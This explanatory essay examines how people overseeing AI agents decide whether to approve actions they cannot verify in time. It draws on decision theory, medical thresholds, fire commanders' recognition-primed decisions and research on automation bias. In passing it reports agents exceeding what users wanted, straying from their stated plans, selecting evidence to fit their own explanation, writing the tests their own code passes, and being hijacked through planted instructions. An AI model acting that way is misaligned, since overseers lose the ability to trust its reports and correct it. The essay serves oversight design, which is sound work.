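# How overseers should decide when they cannot check an AI's work before acting

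## The decision when checking takes longer than acting

Suppose an AI system that looks after a company's servers finds signs that an outsider has the password to the customer database. It asks an engineer for permission to change the password immediately, outside the company's maintenance hours. If the leak is real, each minute of delay exposes customers' records. If it is not, the change gains nothing and cuts off every program that still uses the old password, and nobody has a complete list of those programs. The engineer could find out from the server logs whether the leak is real, but that would take about an hour, and a thief would need only a few minutes to steal the records. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for security software, gives a similar request as an example of an action that may be legitimate but cannot be judged from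 the available context.

Software of this kind is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. The engineer is its overseer, the person with authority to approve, refuse, limit or stop what it does. Verification means using evidence independent of the agent to establish whether an action or output is right, so the agent's own account of the leak does not count.

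Testing an agent before release does not remove the problem. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it runs. But according to Errico, agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far more than a person can review. People faced the same difficulty long before AI. Doctors start treatment before laboratory results arrive, and fire commanders send crews into buildings they cannot inspect.

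### Five possible answers

An overseer has more choices than yes and no.

| Answer | What happens | In the password case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent goes ahead as proposed | It replaces the password now |
| Refuse | The agent does not act | The old password stays in use |
| Hold | The action waits while the overseer gathers evidence | The engineer reads the logs first |
| Approve a limited version | The agent does a smaller or safer part | It blocks outside connections to the database and leaves the password alone |
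| Escalate | Someone with more time, knowledge or authority decides | The engineer wakes the head of security |

Errico's specification has nearly the same five options, called allow, deny, defer, modify and step-up authorization. Products often offer fewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval mechanisms, reports that ChatGPT Actions and the default settings of the agent Manus let the user only allow or deny an action, while the toolkit LangChain also lets the user edit the action before approving it. If the only options are allow and deny, an overseer who wants a limited version of the action has to deny it, write new instructions and wait for another proposal.

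A hold is useful only if evidence will arrive before the chance to act has gone; otherwise it only delays a refusal. Escalation normally includes a hold, because the agent stops until the other person replies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes this suspension in its definition of escalation. Waking the head of security therefore makes sense if that person can answer within minutes, and much less sense otherwise.

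The overseer may also not answer before the time runs out, in which case the system follows a default. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) sets out a design for company software in which a request that times out either ends the action or leaves it on hold, and each organisation chooses which. A system could instead let the agent proceed unless somebody interrupts it. Whoever sets the default does so in advance, without knowing the particular case. For example, a default of refusal would leave a stolen password working all night if the engineer were asleep when the agent asked to disable it.

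### Work that someone can check later, and work that nobody can

If the engineer approves the new password, programs that need the old one will soon fail, and the logs will still be there in the morning. Checking after the decision still lets the overseer repair a mistake and learn how often such requests are sound.

Other decisions never get that answer. Tuberculosis involves both kinds of decision. Laboratory cultures are slow, and de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, note that the results are often missing when the doctor has to decide. Some patients, including people with tuberculosis of the membranes around the brain, are diagnosed and treated without ever getting laboratory confirmation.

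Much of what agents produce resembles those unconfirmed cases. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a long report or a piece of software design often has no single correct answer. People also don't always agree on whether an agent should have acted. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students labelled 156 short scenarios by whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79. Later evidence would not settle the other 77, because the disagreement is partly about what the user's instruction allowed.

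Refusing an action also means never seeing its results, so an overseer who refuses a sound action seldom learns of the mistake. Over months, the record of approved actions will show the overseer's mistaken approvals far more clearly than the mistaken refusals.

### The expected-loss rule

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is harmful, L the loss if it is harmful, and B the benefit if it is sound. Approving is worth, on average,

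(1 − p)B − pL.

Take refusing to be worth 0. Then approving is better than refusing when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L).

If the possible loss is 99 times the benefit, the overseer should approve only when the chance of harm is below 1%.

Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. As de Rooij and colleagues describe it, this threshold is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. For an overseer, approving an action corresponds to treating a patient, and a sound action to a sick patient.

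Checking first adds another possibility. Take an invented case in which p is 2%. The benefit is 3 if the agent acts now and only 1 if it acts after a check, because the delay uses up most of the value. The check catches 90% of harmful actions and never stops a harmless one. Then:

- approving now is worth 0.98 × 3 − 0.02L, or 2.94 − 0.02L;
- checking first is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.1 × L, or 0.98 − 0.002L;
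- refusing is worth 0.

| Loss if harmful | Approve now | Check first | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0 | Approve now |
| 300 | −3.06 | 0.38 | 0 | Check first |
| 1,000 | −17.06 | −1.02 | 0 | Refuse |

With a loss of 100, the check prevents an expected loss of 1.8, but the delay loses 1.96, so checking is not worthwhile. With a loss of 1,000, the check is too weak, because about 0.2% of the actions that pass it are still harmful and a benefit of 1 justifies a risk of at most 0.1%. Checking is best for losses between about 109 and 490.

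Pauker and Kassirer found the same pattern in diagnostic tests, which are worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. With a loss of 300, approving is best when p is below about 0.7%, checking is best from there to about 3.2%, and refusing is best above that. An overseer who cannot put an exact number on p only has to judge which of these three ranges it falls in. The same arithmetic applies to the other answers. A limited version lowers L and usually B as well, and escalation is a check that takes longer but should catch more.

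### What an undo is worth

Refusing was best when a mistake meant a loss of 1,000. If the company can undo the action and so limit the loss to 50, approving now is worth 1.94, checking first 0.88 and refusing 0. Approving now is best again, although the agent is no more reliable than before.

An action is reversible if someone can undo it in full, with tolerable effort and expense, after noticing the error. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set stricter conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the previous state completely, the person undoing the action must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The engineer may be able to reinstate the old password, but that does not bring back customers who gave up during an outage. Whatever the company then does for them is compensation, which Waghmare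 and Sufi distinguish from restoration. Small details of a command can determine whether an action is reversible. Pochampally contrasts an agent that moves a file to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, with one that follows the same instruction by deleting the file permanently.

Undoing an agent's action can do damage by erasing work that other people did afterward. Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a second person had edited after the agent, which erased that person's edits. In one of their database tests, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its starting state, so a check for successful restoration would have passed despite the loss.

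The share of agent actions that are irreversible depends on whether one counts the tools available or how often they are used. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 of the 203 outside the safest class in the most severe one. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, he kept 75 and raised 67. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts actual use instead, and reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model. Both findings can hold, since agents spend most of their calls on routine work. Together they suggest that an overseer could let most calls through and examine a small number closely, provided that something sorts them correctly. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible, which is a safer mistake than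 treating an irreversible tool as reversible.

The undo also has to work when someone needs it. If nobody notices the mistake in time, the loss is still 1,000. In the worked example, approving now remains better than checking first only if the undo succeeds in more than about 94% of harmful cases, and an untested backup does not justify assuming that it will.

### Why the overseer rarely knows p

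The rule needs a probability of harm, and overseers seldom have a good estimate of it. The natural starting point is the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. This is hard to estimate because harmful actions are rare, people don't notice all of them, and the mix changes whenever the agent gets new tools or tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which the company's coding agent went beyond what its user wanted. Staff chose these cases because they were dangerous, so they show what such actions look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

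An alarm can add information about a particular action, but it sometimes lets a harmful action through (a miss) or stops a harmless one (a false alarm). When harmful actions are rare, even a good alarm stops more harmless actions than harmful ones. For example, if 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, an alarm that catches 90% of harmful actions and stops 5% of harmless ones will stop 18 harmful actions and 49 harmless ones. If only 2 of the 1,000 are harmful, it will stop about 2 harmful actions and 50 harmless ones.

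Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on software that looks through the record of an agent's actions for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. If the detector catches a share c of attacks and flags a share f of harmless sessions, the share of its alerts that are correct is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

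One of their detectors scored 0.879 on a common measure of accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, 16% to 86% of the test samples were attacks or anomalies, so a buyer who read only those results would expect far more of the alerts to be genuine.

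Even with 12.2 false alerts for every true one, the overseer should still refuse under the expected-loss rule if the possible loss is more than 12.2 times the benefit. Losing a database that the company cannot replace would easily meet that condition. However, a person who has dismissed twelve alerts in a row reads the thirteenth less carefully. This effect is close to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval.

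### Automation bias

In the worked example, the check catches 90% of harmful actions. If the check is a person reading the agent's work, that figure may be much too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person acts on the machine's wrong advice.

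The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how much people are swayed by advice they believe comes from AI, and error rates in hospitals may differ.

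People who review agents' work have a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most participants had intermediate skills, and the advanced programmers fixed 57%. In the worked example with a loss of 300, a check has to catch at least 84% of harmful actions to be better than refusing outright, and none of these groups came close to that rate. An overseer who plans to take a look before acting should find out how many errors such looks have caught before.

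A more reliable agent makes the person a weaker safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. So as p falls, the catch rate may fall too, and an overseer who has seen only good work is poorly prepared to notice a mistake. People can also show the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice in favour of their own judgement even when the advice is more reliable. Both faults can vary between groups. In Kahn and colleagues' target-identification experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy showed less of this distortion than comparable members of the public, possibly because of their training.

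### What refusing and waiting cost

The worked example gave refusal a value of 0, which is fair only if nothing gets worse while the agent stands idle. In the password case the thief keeps access. Let C be the damage that follows from refusing a sound action. Approving is then better than refusing when

p < (B + C) / (B + C + L).

With a benefit of 3, a loss of 300 and no harm from refusal, the threshold is about 1%. If refusing a sound action does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 7%.

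Doctors routinely adjust how sure they need to be before treating. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. In one study that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors decided on invented cases of possible tuberculosis in people with HIV. Their choices implied that they would treat stable hospital patients once the disease was about 80% likely, and unstable patients once it was 3.4% likely.

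People are less good at setting the general level of the threshold. When asked directly, most doctors in the studies would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, but a calculation from the harms and benefits puts the threshold at 2% to 3%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from an untreated disease. An overseer who weighed harms the same way would refuse too often and would not see the mistake, because refused actions produce no results to check. Some of the gap may not be error, since the calculation may leave out things that doctors rightly care about.

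Waiting also loses benefits and takes up the overseer's attention, and an agent that asks about everything saves no work. Weighing the options takes time as well. Under real urgency, experienced people often skip the comparison, recognize a familiar kind of situation, and take the first workable action that comes to mind, which psychologists call a recognition-primed decision.

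## How fire commanders decide without comparing options

The idea of the recognition-primed decision comes from interviews with fire commanders. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues conducted them for the US Army in 1985, to find out how experienced people decide when lives are at stake and there is almost no time. The commanders said they hardly ever compared options, though the researchers had guessed that they would narrow the choice to two and compare those. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first chief the researchers met said he made no decisions and just followed protocol, but when Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

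### What the commanders reported

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers who averaged 23 years' experience. Each officer talked through an incident that was unusual or hard to command, generally from the past year. The interviewers listened to the whole story, drew up a timeline, and then went back over each moment when the officer could have done something else. The 32 incidents included 156 of these decision points. By the officers' own estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

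At 127 decision points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew the usual response. Commanders compared options at 18 points (just under 12%), and at the other 11 they had to invent a response because the situation was new to them. They seldom recognised a situation by remembering one particular fire. The researchers found only three such memories. In one case, a chief saw billboards above a burning building, remembered one that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, hundreds of earlier fires had merged into a general idea of how a house fire or a factory fire behaves.

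Even when commanders compared options, they did so briefly, without listing and scoring them. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

Comparing options was a poor substitute for experience when a rural oil pumping station caught fire. The fire burned for a week, with flames over 50 feet high and no water on the site, and the fire chiefs from the surrounding small towns had never seen anything like it. They settled only 10 of the 22 decision points by recognition. They argued over options, achieved little in the first two days and spent the third planning. Eventually they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before and saw at once what to do.

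A follow-up study included both novice and expert commanders. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, presents its results alongside those of the first study and several others.

| Who decided | Decision points | Settled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Fire commanders, follow-up, experts | 48 | 58% |
| Fire commanders, follow-up, novices | 33 | 46% |
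| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |

The fall from 80% to 58% among experienced fire commanders is at least partly due to which decisions were counted. Klein explains that the first study included trivial decisions, while the follow-up covered only the harder ones about command. The researchers also counted a decision as analytical if they saw any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly, so the table may understate how much people relied on recognition. Experienced commanders relied on recognition for most of the harder decisions, but far from all of them. Time pressure alone does not explain this reliance, since the engineers were under none and still used recognition for most of their difficult cases.

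### One fire, step by step

In the model that Klein and his colleagues built from these interviews, a commander who recognises a type of situation learns four things at once: which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next, and what people usually do. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular place. If the commander foresees a problem, they amend the action, and if no amendment helps, they drop it and consider the next most typical one. They take the first action that should work and do not search for the best. Because the commander considers only one action at a time, they always have one ready to carry out.

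In one example from the study, a captain arrived at a four-storey apartment building on a snowy December evening in 1981 after someone reported a basement fire. He saw no smoke or flames from the street, but in the basement he found the laundry chute on fire. The table, based on Klein's account, shows how the captain assessed the fire in the basement and again a few minutes later at the front of the building.

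| | In the basement | Back at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Fire in the chute, no smoke outside | Crews report that they are too late; smoke comes from under the roof |
| Type of situation | A fire in a vertical shaft, just starting | A fire spreading through the whole building |
| Goal | Put the fire out | Get the residents out |
| What to watch | How far up the chute the fire has climbed | The front staircase, now the main way out |
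| Expectation | Crews can get above the fire in time | The fire may spread too fast for everyone to escape |
| Usual action | Send hoses to the lower floors | Search the building and call for more crews |

The captain's first decision was a simple match, the most basic form of the model. He recognised the kind of fire and acted, and evacuating the building never crossed his mind. When the crews' reports contradicted what he expected, he turned to the second form, diagnosis, to work out what was happening. He pictured the fire climbing the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and moving along the corridor to the front, which explained the smoke. The new action was then as obvious to him as the first had been. The captain did not use the third form, testing an action in imagination, which commanders use when they have time and the usual action may not fit.

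About 20 people got out, and the crews contained the fire in about an hour. But the captain's first reading was wrong. In their account of the incident, Klein and colleagues blame an incomplete first inspection and call his early corrections "too little, too late". Recognizing the situation gave him a quick answer, and the expectation that came with it let him find out that the answer was wrong.

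### When the expectation fails

In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do in a fire.

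The commander at a plastics factory fire had a more exact expectation, that the smoke would turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were reaching the source. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. Because his expectation included a time limit, he knew when to stop waiting and think again.

Such warnings are a small part of the evidence, since the researchers counted only three decision points where a failure to match led to the change of plan. People can also dismiss a warning. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) examined 25 poor decisions. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, but in some of the other cases the decision maker had all the necessary information and explained away each clue in turn.

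The opposite mistake is to treat a puzzling sign as proof of something sinister. In 1973 an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that had entered Israeli-controlled airspace, appeared to prepare for landing and then turned away to the west. He could not think of a reason an innocent pilot would do that, so he concluded that the plane must not escape. It was a lost passenger flight, and more than 100 people died when Israeli fighters brought it down. Klein thinks that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better way of deciding. But the general's reasoning had a gap, because an innocent explanation can be true even if nobody thinks of it in time. A failed expectation is a good reason to doubt the current explanation, but it is weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

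### Trying an action in imagination

The leader of a rescue squad reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside and doors that would not open. Other firefighters shouted for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool for forcing the doors. The leader noticed that the roof had almost come off and wondered whether his crew could lift the driver out through the top. He spent a few seconds imagining how they would angle the lift, support the driver's back and turn him. He ran through it at least once more and then gave the order. The rescue worked, although the leader had not foreseen that the driver's legs would be stuck under the dashboard.

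A second rescue shows more clearly where this method can go wrong. A semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the metal supports of a highway sign, and the lieutenant in charge had to secure her. He imagined fitting the usual harness, but rejected it because turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, then an improvised way of using it. His fourth idea was a ladder belt, which fastens from behind with one buckle. It worked when he imagined it, and he had taken less than a minute to think of it. But ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slid through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. A rope tied around her wrists would have held her, but he thought of that only afterwards.

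The lieutenant correctly imagined that fitting the harness from behind would strain her back, and tests the next day confirmed it. He missed the problem with the belt's size because he did not think to include that detail. Imagining an action can reveal a problem that the person knows enough to picture, but not one that depends on a fact they have left out. An action that goes smoothly in the imagination feels the same whether or not such a fact is missing.

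### How strong the evidence is

The interviews relied on memory, and the officer whose floor collapsed was describing an event from ten years earlier. Klein and colleagues reply that people remember unusual events better than routine ones. They asked officers what they had seen and heard at each moment, rather than simply asking why they had acted. They also looked for signs of deliberation first, and the officers firmly denied having weighed alternatives. The officers were therefore probably not just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear, but an officer could still have forgotten a comparison that lasted two seconds. The researchers presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

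The commanders may have compared options without being aware of it. Klein replies that anyone who believes this has to prove it, and that people are unlikely to manage an analytical comparison in under a minute. The time limit is a good reason to doubt slow, deliberate analysis, but it is little reason to doubt fast, unconscious comparison. The interviews could not have shown whether that happened.

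The way the researchers counted decisions is a bigger problem. They treated a moment as a decision point if they could name at least two options, even if only a novice would have considered one of them, and they sometimes had to suggest the alternative themselves. This included many moments when an experienced commander would have seen only one option, so the share of comparisons was bound to be low. By the researchers' count, commanders identified more than one option at only 28 of the 156 points, and they compared options at more than half of those 28. The study is therefore good evidence that experience keeps most alternatives from coming to mind, but much weaker evidence that commanders avoid comparing two options once they see both.

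The researchers also deliberately chose challenging incidents. They argue that this should have biased the results against their main finding, because hard cases should involve more deliberation than ordinary ones. That is a fair reply about how commanders choose, but the study did not try to measure how often they are right. Nobody knows how many of the 81% of decisions made by recognition were good.

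Later researchers relied less on memory. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied commanders while a forest fire was still burning and again found that they decided mostly by recognition, especially where expertise was greatest. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) coded first-person video of real incidents in the UK and, separately, showed it to the officers to guide their recollection. The officers' decisions departed markedly from the step-by-step models behind official guidance. The basic observation has held up across different methods, but *Taking Stock of Naturalistic Decision Making*, a review from within the field, lists the quantity and rigour of the field's experiments as a significant challenge.

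Decision quality is easier to measure in chess, because a computer can rate every move. AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions* (2026) describes a study of professional players by Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, in which faster decisions tended to be better. Players may simply be quicker in positions they understand, so this doesn't mean that hurrying helps. Zoltan and Raab (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition*, found that less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, particularly under time pressure. Whether to trust a person's intuition depends on how they acquired it.

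### What an overseer can use

A fire commander reads the situation before arriving at an action, but an overseer receives the proposed action first, along with the agent's account of why it is needed. Klein and colleagues had a category for decisions in which the commander picks from options someone else supplies, and none of their 156 decision points fell into it. Their findings therefore can't show that recognition works for approving an agent's requests.

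A few of the incidents come close, however. At one house fire, a chief heard the roof giving way and told a lieutenant to leave the attic. The lieutenant shouted back that he had a good spot, and the chief let him stay as long as he went no further. Then something fell, and the lieutenant's helmet came flying down the stairs. He was unhurt, and the roof collapsed soon after the crews had left the building. The chief had judged the danger correctly from what he heard, but he gave way to a confident request from someone closer to the work. Limiting how far the lieutenant could go did not protect him from the roof above.

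Overseers also work from different information than fire commanders do. Klein found that people relied more on recognition when conditions were changing and time was short, and more on analysis when the information was abstract text and numbers or when they had to justify their choice. An engineer reading a proposed command is under time pressure but has only text to go on, and may have to defend the decision later. Klein also warns that recognition can lead to tunnel vision when the task is to predict the worst thing an enemy might do. Looking for the worst result of an AI agent's action is a similar task, even if the agent has no hostile intent.

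The engineer loses the most when the agent frames the situation. Suppose the agent in the password case reports a stolen password and attaches three suspicious logins. The engineer now relies on the agent both for a picture of the situation and for the expectations that would normally expose a mistake. If the agent chose the logins because they fitted its explanation, they will match those expectations even if the explanation is wrong. At the plastics factory, crew members reported that the roof felt spongy, and the commander went up to feel it himself, because every roof feels spongy to an inexperienced firefighter. The engineer can likewise open the raw login records and form a view before reading the agent's explanation. Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would ignore decision aids that supply options, or decide worse with them, and would do better with aids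 that help them understand the situation. They did not test this prediction, but it suggests that an approval screen should show the evidence before the recommendation.

An overseer who has an independent view of the situation can use expectations much as the commander at the plastics factory did. Before approving anything, the engineer writes down what should happen and by when. If an outsider is using the password, blocking outside connections should stop the suspicious activity within a minute or so. If the activity continues, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the agent should not take the next step of its plan. This works best when the first step is small and reversible, because the overseer can test the explanation before the larger action begins.

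Testing an action in imagination carries over to overseers even more easily, since it starts from a proposed action and doesn't depend on who proposed it. During one forest fire, a command team planned to move its crews along a main road. A staff member pointed out that a slight change of wind could bring the fire across it, so the team switched to a less convenient road. Fire services in the UK have tried to make this kind of check a habit. The Hippocratic Post describes a rapid mental checklist called Decision Controls, which commanders use once they have an action in mind to consider its goal, its likely consequences, and whether the benefit justifies the risk. Wildfire Today reports that researchers evaluated 48 incident commanders after an hour of training, which aimed to have them make an explicit plan between sizing up an incident and acting, a step commanders tend to skip.

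An engineer who imagines the password change in the same way can picture the old password no longer working, but can't picture what happens next without knowing which programs will fail. Unlike the lieutenant on the overpass, who didn't notice the gap in what he knew about the ladder belt, the engineer can see this gap. It is a reason to block outside connections first and leave the password alone until someone finds out which programs use it.

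## When a reviewer's intuition about an AI agent can be trusted

Klein found out from his interviews how fire commanders decide, but not how often they were right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had learned early to doubt professionals' confidence, including his own. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure each time that he knew how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. After seeing those results, he still felt just as sure about the next candidates.

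Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, and Klein studied its successes. They spent several years looking for points on which they disagreed and published the results in 2009 as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. In it, they agree that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions, neither of which is the person's confidence.

### The two conditions

Both men treat intuition as recognition, as in Klein's model of the fire commanders. Recognition works only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning things a person can observe that have a stable relationship with what happens next. The person also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

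Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it, so traders have no reliable cues to learn, even with years of practice.

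Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands but still gets better at recognising a favourable bet. Misleading feedback is a worse problem than uncertain outcomes. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and made his own predictions come true. Overseers of AI agents can get misleading feedback too. If an approved action leaks data and nobody traces the leak, the lack of any reported problem looks like proof that the approval was sound.

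### Why confidence and experience mislead

People cannot tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from skill or from a guess. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, although a few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs 5. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get it wrong, as do about 90% of students at somewhat less selective ones.

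People's confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and much less on how good it is. Several reports that repeat one weak clue can therefore make a person very sure. This matters when someone reads an agent's account of its own work, because a fluent explanation fits together whether or not it is true. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time but always sounded confident.

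Experience is a better guide than confidence, but only for the task that the person has practised. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is normal in most professions. Auditors can be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Neither the experts nor the people who rely on them can easily see where the skill ends. A programmer with 20 years' experience may spot slow code at a glance but never have seen code written to hide a back door. To judge whether that programmer can catch back doors, a manager would have to ask how many the programmer has seen and how they found out which ones they had missed.

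### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

Klein and Kahneman still had different hunches about how often intuition fails, partly because they had different people in mind. Klein thought of experts who do one job and occasionally meet an unusual case, and he considered noticing that it is unusual to be part of their skill. Kahneman thought of professionals who use their knowledge for a purpose it does not suit, such as a financial analyst who understands a company well and concludes that its shares are underpriced.

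Kahneman and Klein also felt differently about replacing judgement with formulas. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found formulas clearly more accurate than professionals in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. They agreed that formulas do better when cues are weak, because a formula uses them consistently and a person doesn't, and when cues are very strong, because a formula has no lapses of attention. But when an organisation struggled to introduce such a formula, Kahneman tended to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw a reason to doubt the formula.

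Their example of a decision suited to formulas is approving personal loans, where defaults are rare and hard to predict. Harmful agent actions are also rare, which is an argument for using software to look for them. But a formula also needs many similar past cases and stable conditions. Companies have few confirmed cases of harm by agents, and the agents keep changing.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both liked the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. An overseer who has two minutes could do the same before approving a large job.

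### How developers oversee software agents

Programming should be one of the better fields for developing intuition about agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that errors in software surface quickly and a program can often check the result, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. Dhanorkar and her colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, and nearly all used agents several times a week. They described four forms of oversight.

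| Form of oversight | When it happens | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before they give the agent a task | Write standing instructions, list things the agent must never delete |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Draft a plan with the agent, divide the job into small parts |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Skim its log, stop it if it goes astray |
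| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Read the changes, run tests, ask for corrections |

The developers rarely watched an agent work, and the researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and short. When developers did step in, they tended to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Kahneman and Klein would accept this kind of cue, because the developer can time the run and soon finds out whether the agent has strayed.

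Reviewing finished work took more effort because there was a lot of code, and the developers had not written it and understood it only superficially. If they asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts too, so they had to start reading again. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how the code worked, but others had found quicker ways to review.

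### Judging the developers' shortcuts

Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A bad plan is a valid reason to stop an agent, but a good plan does not show that the agent followed it. Developers in the same study also described agents that went off on a tangent, or forgot a design decision after a few hours and made a different one. A reviewer can find such departures only by comparing the plan with the finished work, which is the step that relying on the plan was meant to avoid. A program can easily do part of this comparison by listing the files the agent changed and marking any that the plan did not mention, but this is of little use if the agent has already deleted something that nobody can restore.

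Another shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A failed test is a strong cue, and the developer sees it within minutes. A passed test shows only that the code doesn't contain the errors the test looks for, and the agent may have written the test. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the specification captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet. In the experiment with 36 programmers described earlier, participants also missed most of the defects that passed the automatic tests. Developers often see that a test was right to fail, but they may not learn for months, if ever, that a test wrongly passed. Their trust in passed tests therefore rests largely on their experience with failed ones.

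Developers also skimmed summaries, function names, or diagrams that they had asked the agent to draw. One was satisfied when the agent's changes matched its stated reasons, which is a weak cue because the agent produced both. Another looked for important files that the agent had left out of its analysis. This works better because the developer knows independently which files matter. In either case, the reviewer gets no signal when the check fails, because skimming past an error feels the same as skimming a page without one.

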